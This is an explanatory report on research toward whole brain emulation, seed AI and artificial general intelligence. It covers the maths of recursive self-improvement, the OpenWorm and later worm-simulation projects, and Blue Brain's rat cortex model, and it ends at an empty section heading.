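# Whole brain emulation, seed AI and artificial general intelligence in the late 2010s: the state of research and why no clear success had been reported

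## Three research aims and what would count as success

Most artificial intelligence (AI) in the late 2010s was narrow AI, meaning systems built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A spam filter, for example, could not translate a letter. Three research aims went beyond this. Whole brain emulation (WBE) would reproduce the internal causal workings of a whole brain in a computer model, at a chosen level of detail. A seed AI would be able to understand and rewrite itself, and would grow far more capable than its designers made it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system that can do the wide range of cognitive tasks people can do, including tasks nobody built it for.

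Writers often treat these aims together because success in one might help with the others. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) counts emulating a human brain as one of three ways to reach AGI, along with writing programs from scratch and writing programs that borrow some of the brain's design. This makes sense for a human brain, since a faithful copy could do what the person could do. A faithful copy of a fruit fly's brain would also be a complete success for WBE, but it would have only a fly's abilities.

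An emulation also need not improve itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls a method of building human-level AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible, since past a certain point a better emulation is only a closer copy of the same brain. Faster hardware or deliberate changes to the copy might still help. Eth accepts that an emulated person could edit their own code, but expects this to progress slowly because the brain's architecture is so messy.

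Chalmers notes that a seed AI could in principle start far below human intelligence, as long as it could improve itself or design a better successor. He adds that humans are the clearest case of a system with this capacity, and that nobody knows whether anything less intelligent has it. An AGI does not have to resemble a brain or rewrite itself. It could come from machine learning or from artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the better ones survive. A machine that could take on any office job would meet the definition even if it never changed its own code.

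### Whole brain emulation

The field's vocabulary comes largely from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report that followed a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level functions of another machine, such as one that lets a laptop run games written for an old console. In their usage, an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce a system's outward results, while a simulation mimics the results.

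They also give stricter definitions of simulation and emulation. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t. One rule turns the present state and the inputs I into the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another turns the state into outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Without this condition, a model with the wrong rule for changing state could still give the right outputs if G were chosen to compensate.

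A model of a brain is unlikely to pass the strict test of matching the original exactly. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might equally have done.

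Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) drew the same distinction and illustrated it with a large language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the actual memory trace, or report that there was none. A diary holds far less information than the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages, so even a striking outward resemblance is weak evidence of emulation.

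*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) departs from this usage by describing WBE as a "mechanistic simulation" of the whole brain. It uses "mechanistic" to make the distinction that Sandberg and Bostrom make with the word "emulation".

The largest scientific uncertainty is how much detail an emulation needs. The 2008 report lists eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. At the fourth, a model contains individual neurons that fire spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal. The fifth adds ion channels, currents and voltages across the cell membrane, and the sixth adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that WBE would need something between the fourth level and the sixth. WBE assumes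 what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level the finer details stop mattering individually, much as a computer's logic does not depend on the path of each electron. If brains have no such level, any coarser model will miss causes that matter, and WBE in the intended sense is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that only experiment can settle whether such a level exists.

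Their ladder of success criteria is more practical, because it gives intermediate results a place.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list in one database, with a model component for each component of the brain |
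| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows a substantial range of basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to that of one particular brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |

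The three higher criteria are filling a person's social role, having a conscious mind, and being the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom include them for completeness but mostly set them aside because they are hard to turn into tests. They also state that the lowest levels, a parts list, a scan and a database, do not amount to an emulation. The same must hold for a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses (junctions) between them, because it is a large part of the database and contains nothing that runs.

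People inside the field have criticized the ladder. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop, said that those involved largely agreed the document was not really a roadmap. He said it dealt almost entirely with acquiring data on structure and did not explicitly address "system identification", which means working out what rules an unknown component follows. This gap is serious because a scan can show that two neurons connect without showing how strongly one drives the other, or how that changes with use.

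On their project page, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues tried to set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation, which they named a "minimal brain emulation". Under their definition, the model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent the diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons and operate on the timescale of neuronal spiking. A point neuron is a model cell without shape or internal compartments. A common kind, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, sums its inputs, loses charge over time and spikes when the total reaches a threshold.

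These criteria set a high standard for wiring but a low one for what happens inside a cell. They accept point neurons, which belong to the fourth of the eleven levels set out in 2008, at the coarse end of what the workshop thought necessary. The team's report sets the threshold for "whole brain" at 90% of the neurons, while the project page sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. In a worm with 302 neurons, the difference is about 15 cells.

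An emulation can meet the minimal criteria without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity and describe two ways to measure it. Researchers can compare the model's activity with recordings from the living brain that were not used to build it. They can also use embodiment, which means connecting the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that its actions change what it senses, and comparing its behaviour with the animal's. The first method is limited by incomplete recordings. As of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best coverage was roughly half the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans* and about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish. A model could therefore meet every minimal criterion before anyone could check it completely.

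### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

The idea behind seed AI is older than the name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought that building the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He left open what principles its successors would use.

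Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine already far more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who later worked at MIRI, proposed a lower starting point. In the mailing-list message *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again. He expected this to continue until the AI reached the limits of its hardware or could develop nanotechnology. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* describes a program that would probably begin with minimal intelligence and do all its rewriting without human intervention.

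Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, says that nobody knows the minimum intelligence a seed AI would need, but guesses that it is about human level. If he is right, a seed AI has to be an AGI first, and the two aims nearly merge in practice even though their definitions differ.

Plenty of ordinary software changes itself, so the definition has to specify which kind of change counts. Yampolskiy distinguishes three kinds. Self-modification alters a program's code without making it better at anything. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to escape detection but still do exactly what they did before. Self-improvement makes a program perform better while its basic method stays much the same. Genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, are an example, and their gains usually shrink once they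 have found the easy improvements. Recursive self-improvement requires each version of a program to be better than the last at producing its successor. Such a program could completely replace its original method, and do so many times. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software of this kind.

He gives the example of a compiler that translates source code into machine instructions and also makes the code faster. Applied to its own source code, the compiler might become 20% faster. A second application might add 3%, and after a few more the gains would reach zero, even though each round used the improved compiler.

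If the first gain has size g and each gain makes possible a further gain r times as large, the total is g + rg + r²g + …, which approaches a ceiling of g/(1 − r) for any r below 1. That ceiling is twice the first gain when r is 0.5 and ten times when r is 0.9. At r = 1 every round adds as much as the first, so the total grows without limit, and above 1 each round adds more than the last. In the compiler example r starts at 3/20, or 0.15, which would put the ceiling below 24% even if the ratio held. Chalmers gives another example of diminishing returns, where a 10% increase in intelligence yields 5% in the next generation and then 2.5%. With r at 0.5, the gains add up to 20%, or about 21% if each builds on the one before.

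The same threshold appears in nuclear physics. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first artificial self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in December 1942. The team tracked k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. As they drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, k rose, and each time the neutron count climbed and levelled off. When k reached 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. For AI, Yudkowsky sketches a "fizzle" with k below 1, steady growth with k slightly above it, and an explosion with k far above it. He uses the comparison only to argue that the return on reinvested intelligence determines which of these very different futures follows, and that nobody had a good estimate of that return.

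A single improvement gives the first gain, g, but not r, the ratio of each gain to the one before. Even several rounds may mislead. After three rounds, the total gain is 2.71g if r is 0.9 and 3.31g if r is 1.1, a difference that a noisy measurement could easily hide. After fifty rounds, the first process has nearly stopped at about 10g and the second has passed 1,100g. The ratio may also fall over time as a program uses up the easier improvements. A seed AI would succeed if it kept r at or above 1 over many rounds without human help. Physics limits all computation, so r could not stay there forever, but a process that stopped only at those limits would still count as a success.

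The condition about human help excludes the most common kind of progress, in which programmers use software tools to write better software tools. Yampolskiy calls this indirect recursive improvement; in the direct kind, the system makes all the changes itself. When people supply the new ideas, the joint effort may progress quickly even though the return on the program's own work is far below 1. Yampolskiy also excludes gains from buying more hardware. A program that adds memory runs better but is no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to design a faster type of memory.

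A program that improves itself "without human help" can still take in data, and a result by Matt Mahoney, which Yampolskiy reports, suggests that it should. If each program in a series writes the next without outside input, the information in the nth program can grow only about as fast as the logarithm of n, because anyone could rebuild that program from the first one and the number n. Such a program might become much faster at what it does, but it would learn almost nothing about the world.

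Yampolskiy also sets out an argument that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program that supposedly cannot solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of the solution. The original program could therefore solve the problem, which contradicts the starting assumption. The argument works only if "can solve" covers everything a program might do after any amount of rewriting. Engineers compare versions by what each does with a fixed amount of time and memory, and on that measure a later version can outperform the one that wrote it.

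Measuring the gains is a harder problem. If one version plays better chess and the next plays better poker, it is unclear which is the improvement. Chalmers points out that the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on how intelligence is measured, since growth without limit on one measure can level off on another. He suggests setting "intelligence" aside and looking for a particular ability that feeds back into itself, such as programming skill. It is then a separate question whether the abilities people care about, such as scientific ability, improve along with it.

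### Artificial general intelligence

AGI has the loosest definition of the three. Mark Gubrud proposed an early one in 1997, according to *A Definition of AGI* (2025). In 2007, *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection of papers edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, did much to establish a field under that name. Its preface describes AGI "loosely speaking" as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve many kinds of complex problems in many contexts and learn to solve new ones. The editors acknowledge there that general intelligence is not fully well defined. By the late 2010s, a shorter definition was also in use. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) defines AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and does not mention self-understanding.

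The working definition given at the start requires both breadth and the ability to handle tasks the system wasn't built for. Breadth alone isn't enough, because a company could put a thousand narrow programs behind one menu, and the bundle would cover a thousand tasks but fail at any other. People can handle unfamiliar tasks, though usually badly at first, and narrow AI lacked this ability.

The definition does not specify how many tasks are enough, how well a system must do them, or which people it must match. Proposed answers vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds several in current use, including a standard common in expert surveys, under which a machine must carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* asks for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and recommends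 publishing a system's profile across different abilities along with any single score. It also mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI by its ability to generate $100 billion. It reasonably objects to economic definitions on the grounds that the iPhone has earned billions without having general intelligence.

Researchers proposed both formal and practical tests of general ability but did not agree that any of them was decisive. More evidence about what systems can do has not settled the disagreement. In 2023, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts, a research team wrote that it saw "sparks" of AGI in a new language model. The people who argued about the claim largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as general intelligence. The same system can be an AGI under one definition and fall short under another,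 so anyone judging a project has to state the standard they are using. This matters less for projects of the late 2010s, because a system that could do only the tasks its makers had prepared it for fails every definition that requires it to handle new ones.

Between 2015 and 2019 researchers pursued all three aims, some in projects with much older origins, and none reported a clear success. Their work ranged from a computer model of a worm to programs that rewrote parts of themselves and a language model that attempted tasks without training examples. This report describes what each project's researchers attempted, what they achieved, and what was still missing to meet their aim. It also covers which of the missing pieces researchers had supplied by December 2026.

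## OpenWorm: simulating a worm with 302 neurons

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists have named every one, because the same cells appear in nearly the same places in each animal. It was the first animal whose connectome was mapped. This made it the natural first test of WBE, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and anyone who hopes to copy one should first be able to copy a worm's. Computing power is not the obstacle, because ordinary consumer hardware can run a model of the worm's nervous system, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

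John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published the connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They cut worms into very thin slices and photographed them under an electron microscope. Their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so they traced the neurons from print to print with coloured pens. Their map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. It combined slices from several worms. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 paper that revised the map, notes that the original had a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly.

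The blogger Jeff Kaufman reviewed early attempts to simulate the worm in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011). A group at the University of Oregon planned a complete model in the late 1990s but never published a paper on it. A group at Sony in Japan released an initial report in 1998 and apparently stopped there. Around 2004, researchers at Hiroshima University got further, simulating a worm that backed away when poked on the head. They did not know how strong the connections between the neurons were, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right movement. Kaufman called this step "kind of cheating". The model moved like a worm, but nobody could tell whether the same mechanism produced the movement in a real worm.

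According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, OpenWorm began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole *C. elegans* brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had a team. They wanted behaviour to emerge from the simulated biology. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues wrote in *OpenWorm* (2014) that a model that behaves exactly like the worm is necessary but not sufficient, because biologists also need to match what they measure in the laboratory to variables in the model. This is close to the distinction between emulation and simulation.

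### How the software worked

OpenWorm's software is a chain of programs, which Sarma, Lee and colleagues describe in *OpenWorm* (2018). The chain starts with models of ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through a cell's membrane and so control its voltage. Contributors took measurements from published graphs and fitted equations for how each kind of channel opens and closes. The channel models are used by c302, a program that builds a model of the nervous system from the connectome. It calculates the voltages of neurons and muscle cells, and then the calcium level inside each muscle cell. A second program, Sibernetic, converts the calcium levels into forces that contract the muscles of a simulated body in a simulated liquid or gel. The team can then compare the body's movement with videos of real worms.

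c302 lets users choose among four main levels of detail. The coarsest uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the finest gives each neuron its branching shape and ion channels. But Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *c302* that all the neurons in a model then shared one set of cell parameters, whatever their type. By default, c302 set the strength of a connection by counting its synapses. It treated the connection as inhibitory if the sending neuron used the chemical messenger GABA, and as excitatory otherwise.

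Gleeson and colleagues' worked example, forward crawling, used 39 neurons and 96 muscle cells and assumed, for simplicity, that every connection had the same strength. They supplied the rhythm by feeding a hypothetical signal into two of the motor neurons, and the simulated muscles then became active in a pattern for crawling. Because the rhythm was an input, the simulation couldn't show how a real worm generates it, which is a large part of what a model of crawling should explain.

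In the version of OpenWorm that Sarma and colleagues describe, people set the activity of the neurons by hand. Signals ran only from the nervous system to the body, so the simulated worm could not feel what it touched or how it was bent. Direct electrical recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so the team based the others on similar channels in other species. The project had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries but no central source of funding. People who asked when they could turn the simulation on were told that prototype code already let the connectome drive the body, but that the level of detail was "inadequate for biological research".

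This is a partly filled brain database, the second level on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, and a model with hand-set neurons cannot reach the third. The team's next goal was more modest. OpenWorm wanted its model to respond to a tap on the dish as a real worm does, by stopping its forward crawl and backing up. Even this would need a working sense of touch and a nervous system that could switch between two behaviours.

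### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In 2014 the website Science Alert told its readers that an international team had uploaded the mind of a roundworm. The story concerned a Lego robot that ran a simple program based on the worm's connectome and did some of the things a worm does. In *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms*, Kaufman explained why this was not an upload. The program used a very simple kind of model neuron, which multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results and fires if the total is above a threshold θ:

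w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ

The connectome shows which inputs a neuron has, but not their weights or the neuron's threshold, θ. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B. If both weights are 1 and θ is 0.5, it fires when either input is active. If θ is 1.5, it fires only when both are. If B's weight is −1 and θ is 0.5, it fires when A is active and B is silent. The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases. As far as Kaufman could tell, the robot's programmer had set every weight to +1 or −1.

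Most of the worm's neurons probably pass on smoothly varying signals instead of firing spikes. It can also be unclear whether a connection excites or inhibits, because many neurons send both kinds of signal. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron called AFD. It has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, but overall it excites AIY through another.

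The second chemical is a neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule that can drift to cells with no synapse from the sender. A wiring diagram does not show these routes. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included any. Dopamine, another chemical signal, changes a worm's crawling speed when it finds food. The OpenWorm models of 2014 left dopamine out and so could not reproduce this change.

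Researchers can also estimate the unknown values by adjusting them until the model behaves like a worm, as the Hiroshima group did. However, many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour, according to *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023). A successful fit therefore does not show that the values are right, and a model with the wrong ones may fail when conditions change.

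Learning was also missing. Worms can learn to associate a temperature with food and then seek out that temperature. Kaufman argued that they do this without growing new neurons or connections, so the strengths of existing connections must change. In the simulations he knew of, the strengths were fixed. Nobody had measured them in an individual worm either, so the robot could not be a copy of one. As a test, he proposed training one group of worms to respond to a signal in one way and a second group to respond in the opposite way, then scanning and simulating both. If each simulated worm responded as its original had learned to, that would be good progress. The simulated worms should also be able to learn something new.

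### Nemaload and the argument over slow progress

In 2011, David Dalrymple, then at MIT, had made much the same case against relying on the connectome. He compared it to a circuit diagram with the component symbols erased and only the wires left. His project, Nemaload, was to measure what the components did. It would use optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons respond to light, to disturb individual neurons thousands of times in living worms and record how the rest of the network reacted. Software would choose each new disturbance based on earlier results. Dalrymple expected to finish in two to three years and wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020.

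It was still open in 2020. According to Asterisk, Dalrymple had abandoned Nemaload in 2012. He later wrote that with a million dollars of initial funding, he would not have had to cancel it when he did.

Kaufman had been more pessimistic from the start. In 2011 he guessed that a worm simulation was about ten years away. People had already been trying for 15 years, so the total for a worm would be 25. He supposed that a human would take 100 times as much discovery and innovation, or 2,500 years, but that early successes might attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold, reducing this to 250. He concluded that nobody would upload a human this century. Ten years later there was still no convincing worm simulation, and some readers concluded that if decades of work could not copy 302 neurons, emulating a human brain was a distant fantasy.

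This calculation is weak because it measures effort in calendar years, although people mostly were not working steadily. Two of the three early projects barely started, Nemaload was short-lived, and OpenWorm depended on volunteers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that even in 2025 fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation, for any species. Kaufman made clear that the factors of 100 and 10 were guesses.

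Researchers also lacked the necessary tools. For decades they measured a neuron's electrical properties mainly by patch clamping, which requires placing an electrode on each cell by hand. Asterisk's essay puts the practical limit at about three neurons at a time. Much better fluorescent markers of neural activity arrived between 2013 and 2015. In 2021, a colour-coding method called NeuroPAL let researchers tell which glowing dot was which neuron.

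David Hall, who worked on the original connectome data, had advised against simulating the worm until more was known about how its neurons and synapses function. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth passed this advice on to Kaufman in 2011 and suggested that a well-studied part of the mammalian nervous system, such as the retina, might be easier to simulate. Larson replied that no part of a mammal's brain was known in such detail, and that building a simulation would show biologists which measurements they needed to make.

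Hall's warning has held up better than Larson's optimism about the model. "Data was the limiting factor all along," Haspel and colleagues concluded about OpenWorm in 2023. They also thought that starting the simulation had been a massive step in the right direction. The measurements they listed as missing are much like those OpenWorm had lacked.

### Measuring the signals

Randi and colleagues carried out an experiment close to the one Dalrymple had proposed. They bred worms whose neurons both responded to light and glowed when active. In each of 113 worms, they stimulated a single neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes and watched the other neurons in the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of the possible pairs in the head. Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs, about 6% of those measured, were "functionally connected", meaning that stimulating the first neuron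 reliably changed the activity of the second.

They then tested whether the connectome could have predicted these responses. Their model took the strengths of connections from synapse counts and the signs from gene activity, and it followed signals along every route through the network. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But for the sizes of the responses across all pairs, R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. When the team fitted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to the measured responses, the match improved but was still poor.

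Part of the explanation is that neurons can also signal to each other without wired connections. A neuron called RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet many other neurons responded when the team stimulated it. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, three types of neuron responded less or not at all. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides, some of them in under a second.

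The experiment was limited because the worms were held still and the genetic changes had slowed their average crawling speed to at most 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Some of the disagreement could also come from wrong assumptions in the model rather than the connectome. Still, the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, which is the kind of evidence an emulation needs.

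Wiring still matters. In a follow-up study from the same laboratory, described in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Matthew Creamer and colleagues trained a model on part of the activity data and had it predict the rest. The model could send signals only along the connections in the connectome, and its predictions were good, even for many pairs of neurons with no direct synapse. It did badly when the researchers scrambled the connectome or removed the restriction. So the wiring limits what the network can do, and measurements of activity are needed to find out which of the remaining possibilities is real.

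### Worm models up to 2026

Groups outside OpenWorm also built worm models. At the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Eli Shlizerman and Jimin Kim of the University of Washington presented a model with 279 neurons, as well as muscles and a body, in which forces on the body fed back into the nervous system. That is 92% of the worm's neurons, enough for a "whole brain" by the looser of the two thresholds that Zanichelli and colleagues give. The model produced movements typical of the worm, so including most of its neurons was evidently not the hardest part of simulating it.

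The most detailed recent model is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team at Peking University published in December 2024. It reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes and body model and adds the feedback OpenWorm lacked in 2018, so what the simulated worm senses affects how it moves. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of the neurons against patch-clamp recordings and inferred the properties of the others from their functional groups. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real one does.

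The team again searched for synapse values that worked, but the target was recorded brain activity and not just movement, so the values are more tightly constrained than those of the Hiroshima model. Lifelike movement alone is weak evidence that a model is faithful; *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a worm connectome that drives a realistically walking fly body. BAAIWorm is more faithful than OpenWorm was in 2018, but it has only 45% of the worm's neurons and one main behaviour. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of large brain models, reasonably treats it as a model of a specific kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin of the worm's nervous system.

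Another approach skips the biology and trains artificial neural networks to predict neural activity directly. Quilee Simeon and colleagues did this with pooled recordings from 284 worms. The predictions held for roughly 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. In the type of network that gained most from extra data, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. The researchers estimated that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms. That is nearly five doublings, which would cut the error about ninefold for a prediction nine times as long. Even then, the network would be a simulation in the strict sense, because it would not have to work as the worm does.

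The work of 2025 and 2026 has mostly been narrower. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, models a core set of neurons that control crawling forwards and backwards. It simulates the stimulation experiment of Randi and colleagues, one neuron at a time, so that readers can compare the simulated responses with the measured ones. Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, used worm connectomes as fixed networks for computing tasks and found that randomized networks of the same size often did better. This result is of little relevance to emulation, because the tasks were not ones the worm itself performs. Scrambling the connectome made predictions worse in Creamer's study, where the task was to predict real worm activity.

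Haspel and colleagues have proposed getting the missing data by stimulating and recording neurons in very large numbers of worms, to measure how every neuron's output depends on its inputs. There are about 90,000 ordered pairs among 302 neurons, and the researchers estimate that one automated setup could process about 50,000 worms a year. As of September 2025, they had not published a budget or a funding plan. OpenWorm is still active. Its recent design documents, including the *Master Reference List*, cite a map of which neuropeptides act on which receptors and list patch-clamp recordings as the first tier of data for checking its models.

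## The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

OpenWorm's contributors had a wiring diagram but did not know how strong the connections were. Researchers who wanted to simulate a mammal's brain lacked even the diagram, so two large projects led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram tried to calculate where the connections would probably be.

Markram started the Blue Brain Project in May 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, in partnership with IBM. According to *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014), the project first aimed to simulate a column of about 100,000 neurons in a rat's neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. In July 2009, Markram announced a much larger goal at a TED conference in Oxford, saying that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that it could be done in ten years.

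A year later the European Commission invited proposals for ten-year technology projects worth €1 billion each. The Human Brain Project was one of two winners in January 2013 and began that October, with Markram as its director. Its central aim was a computer simulation of the human brain, with tens of billions of neurons, as Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reported. Official descriptions also raised the possibility of new treatments for brain diseases and new kinds of computer. Frégnac and Laurent explain that about €430 million of the €1 billion would go from the Commission to a core team, and that most of the rest depended on outside scientists raising money from national and regional funders.

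### Building cortex from samples

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, October 2015) presented Blue Brain's best-known result, a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The tissue came from the area that handles touch from the hind limb in two-week-old rats.

The team first recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of living tissue and stained them to show their shapes. The stain worked well enough for experts to classify 2,052 of the neurons, and the team traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions.

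Next the team sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape and position. They also injected currents into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 electrical types, such as steady firing and stuttering. Neurons of the same shape can fire in different ways, so combining the two classifications gave 207 types. For each one, software adjusted the amounts of up to 13 kinds of ion channel until a model neuron fired like the recorded ones.

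To fill the volume, the team counted cells in stained tissue and measured the thickness of each layer. They had too few traced neurons, so they made copies with slightly different branch angles and lengths. A program then scattered these neurons through the layers in roughly the proportions found in the sample.

A program generated the wiring from rules. It first searched for every place where one neuron's axon (its output fibre) came close enough to another neuron's dendrite (an input branch) to form a synapse. Real neurons form synapses at only a small fraction of such places, so the program had to delete most of the roughly 640 million it found. Connected neurons in the cortex usually share several synapses, so it removed the contacts between pairs that touched at too few points. It then deleted others at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements from real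 tissue. About one contact in 17 remained, giving about 8 million connections from one neuron to another, less than 1% of the number possible among 31,000 neurons.

Finally, the team had to give each synapse a strength. The 55 neuron shapes allowed 1,941 plausible types of connection, and nobody had measured the strength of the vast majority. For those, the team used averages from broadly similar connections. When they tested the model, signals between neurons were consistently too weak. They concluded that the published strengths were too low, and raised them about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones. Markram and colleagues wrote that their simulations reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning", but this refers to later tests on the whole network, which they ran after correcting the strengths.

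In one of those tests, the simulated fluid around the neurons contained as much calcium as laboratories normally use, and the neurons fired together in slow bursts, about one a second, as they do in real slices. When the team lowered the calcium to roughly the level in a living brain, the neurons fired irregularly instead. The team then lowered the calcium in real slices and saw the same change. This is stronger evidence for the model than a match with old data, because the team ran the simulation before the experiment.

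The model also matched several experiments on living animals fairly well. For example, after a simulated flick of a whisker, inhibitory neurons generally responded before excitatory ones, as they do in real rats. However, too few of the simulated neurons reduced their firing after the flick. The model also did not alternate between stable active and quiet states, which the cortex of a living animal can do.

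Some of these failures probably occurred because the model contained so little of the brain. The team estimated that only 20% of the synapses in that piece of cortex come from neurons inside it. The other 147 million belong to fibres from elsewhere, and the model used simple substitutes for them or left them out. It also omitted gap junctions, glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and plasticity, the changes in connections that allow learning.

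A more basic limit is that rule-based wiring can model typical young rat cortex but cannot copy any one rat's. The team used measurements from many animals and set many of the details at random. They built 42 versions of the circuit, some using layer measurements from individual rats and others using averages. If, for example, 5% of neurons of one type connect to neurons of another type, every version would have a rate of about 5%, but the connected pairs would differ. If a rat had learned something by changing particular synapses, a version built this way could contain the same changes only by luck.

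A bigger model would not have fixed this. It could help with the "species generic" emulation on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, but emulating an individual requires data from that individual. The 2015 circuit also fell far short of a minimal brain emulation because its wiring was inferred and it had only about 0.015% of a rat's neurons. Blue Brain later published partial rat models with up to 4.2 million neurons (Schons, 2025, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*), which is still only about 2% of the rat's total.

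### The cat-scale simulation

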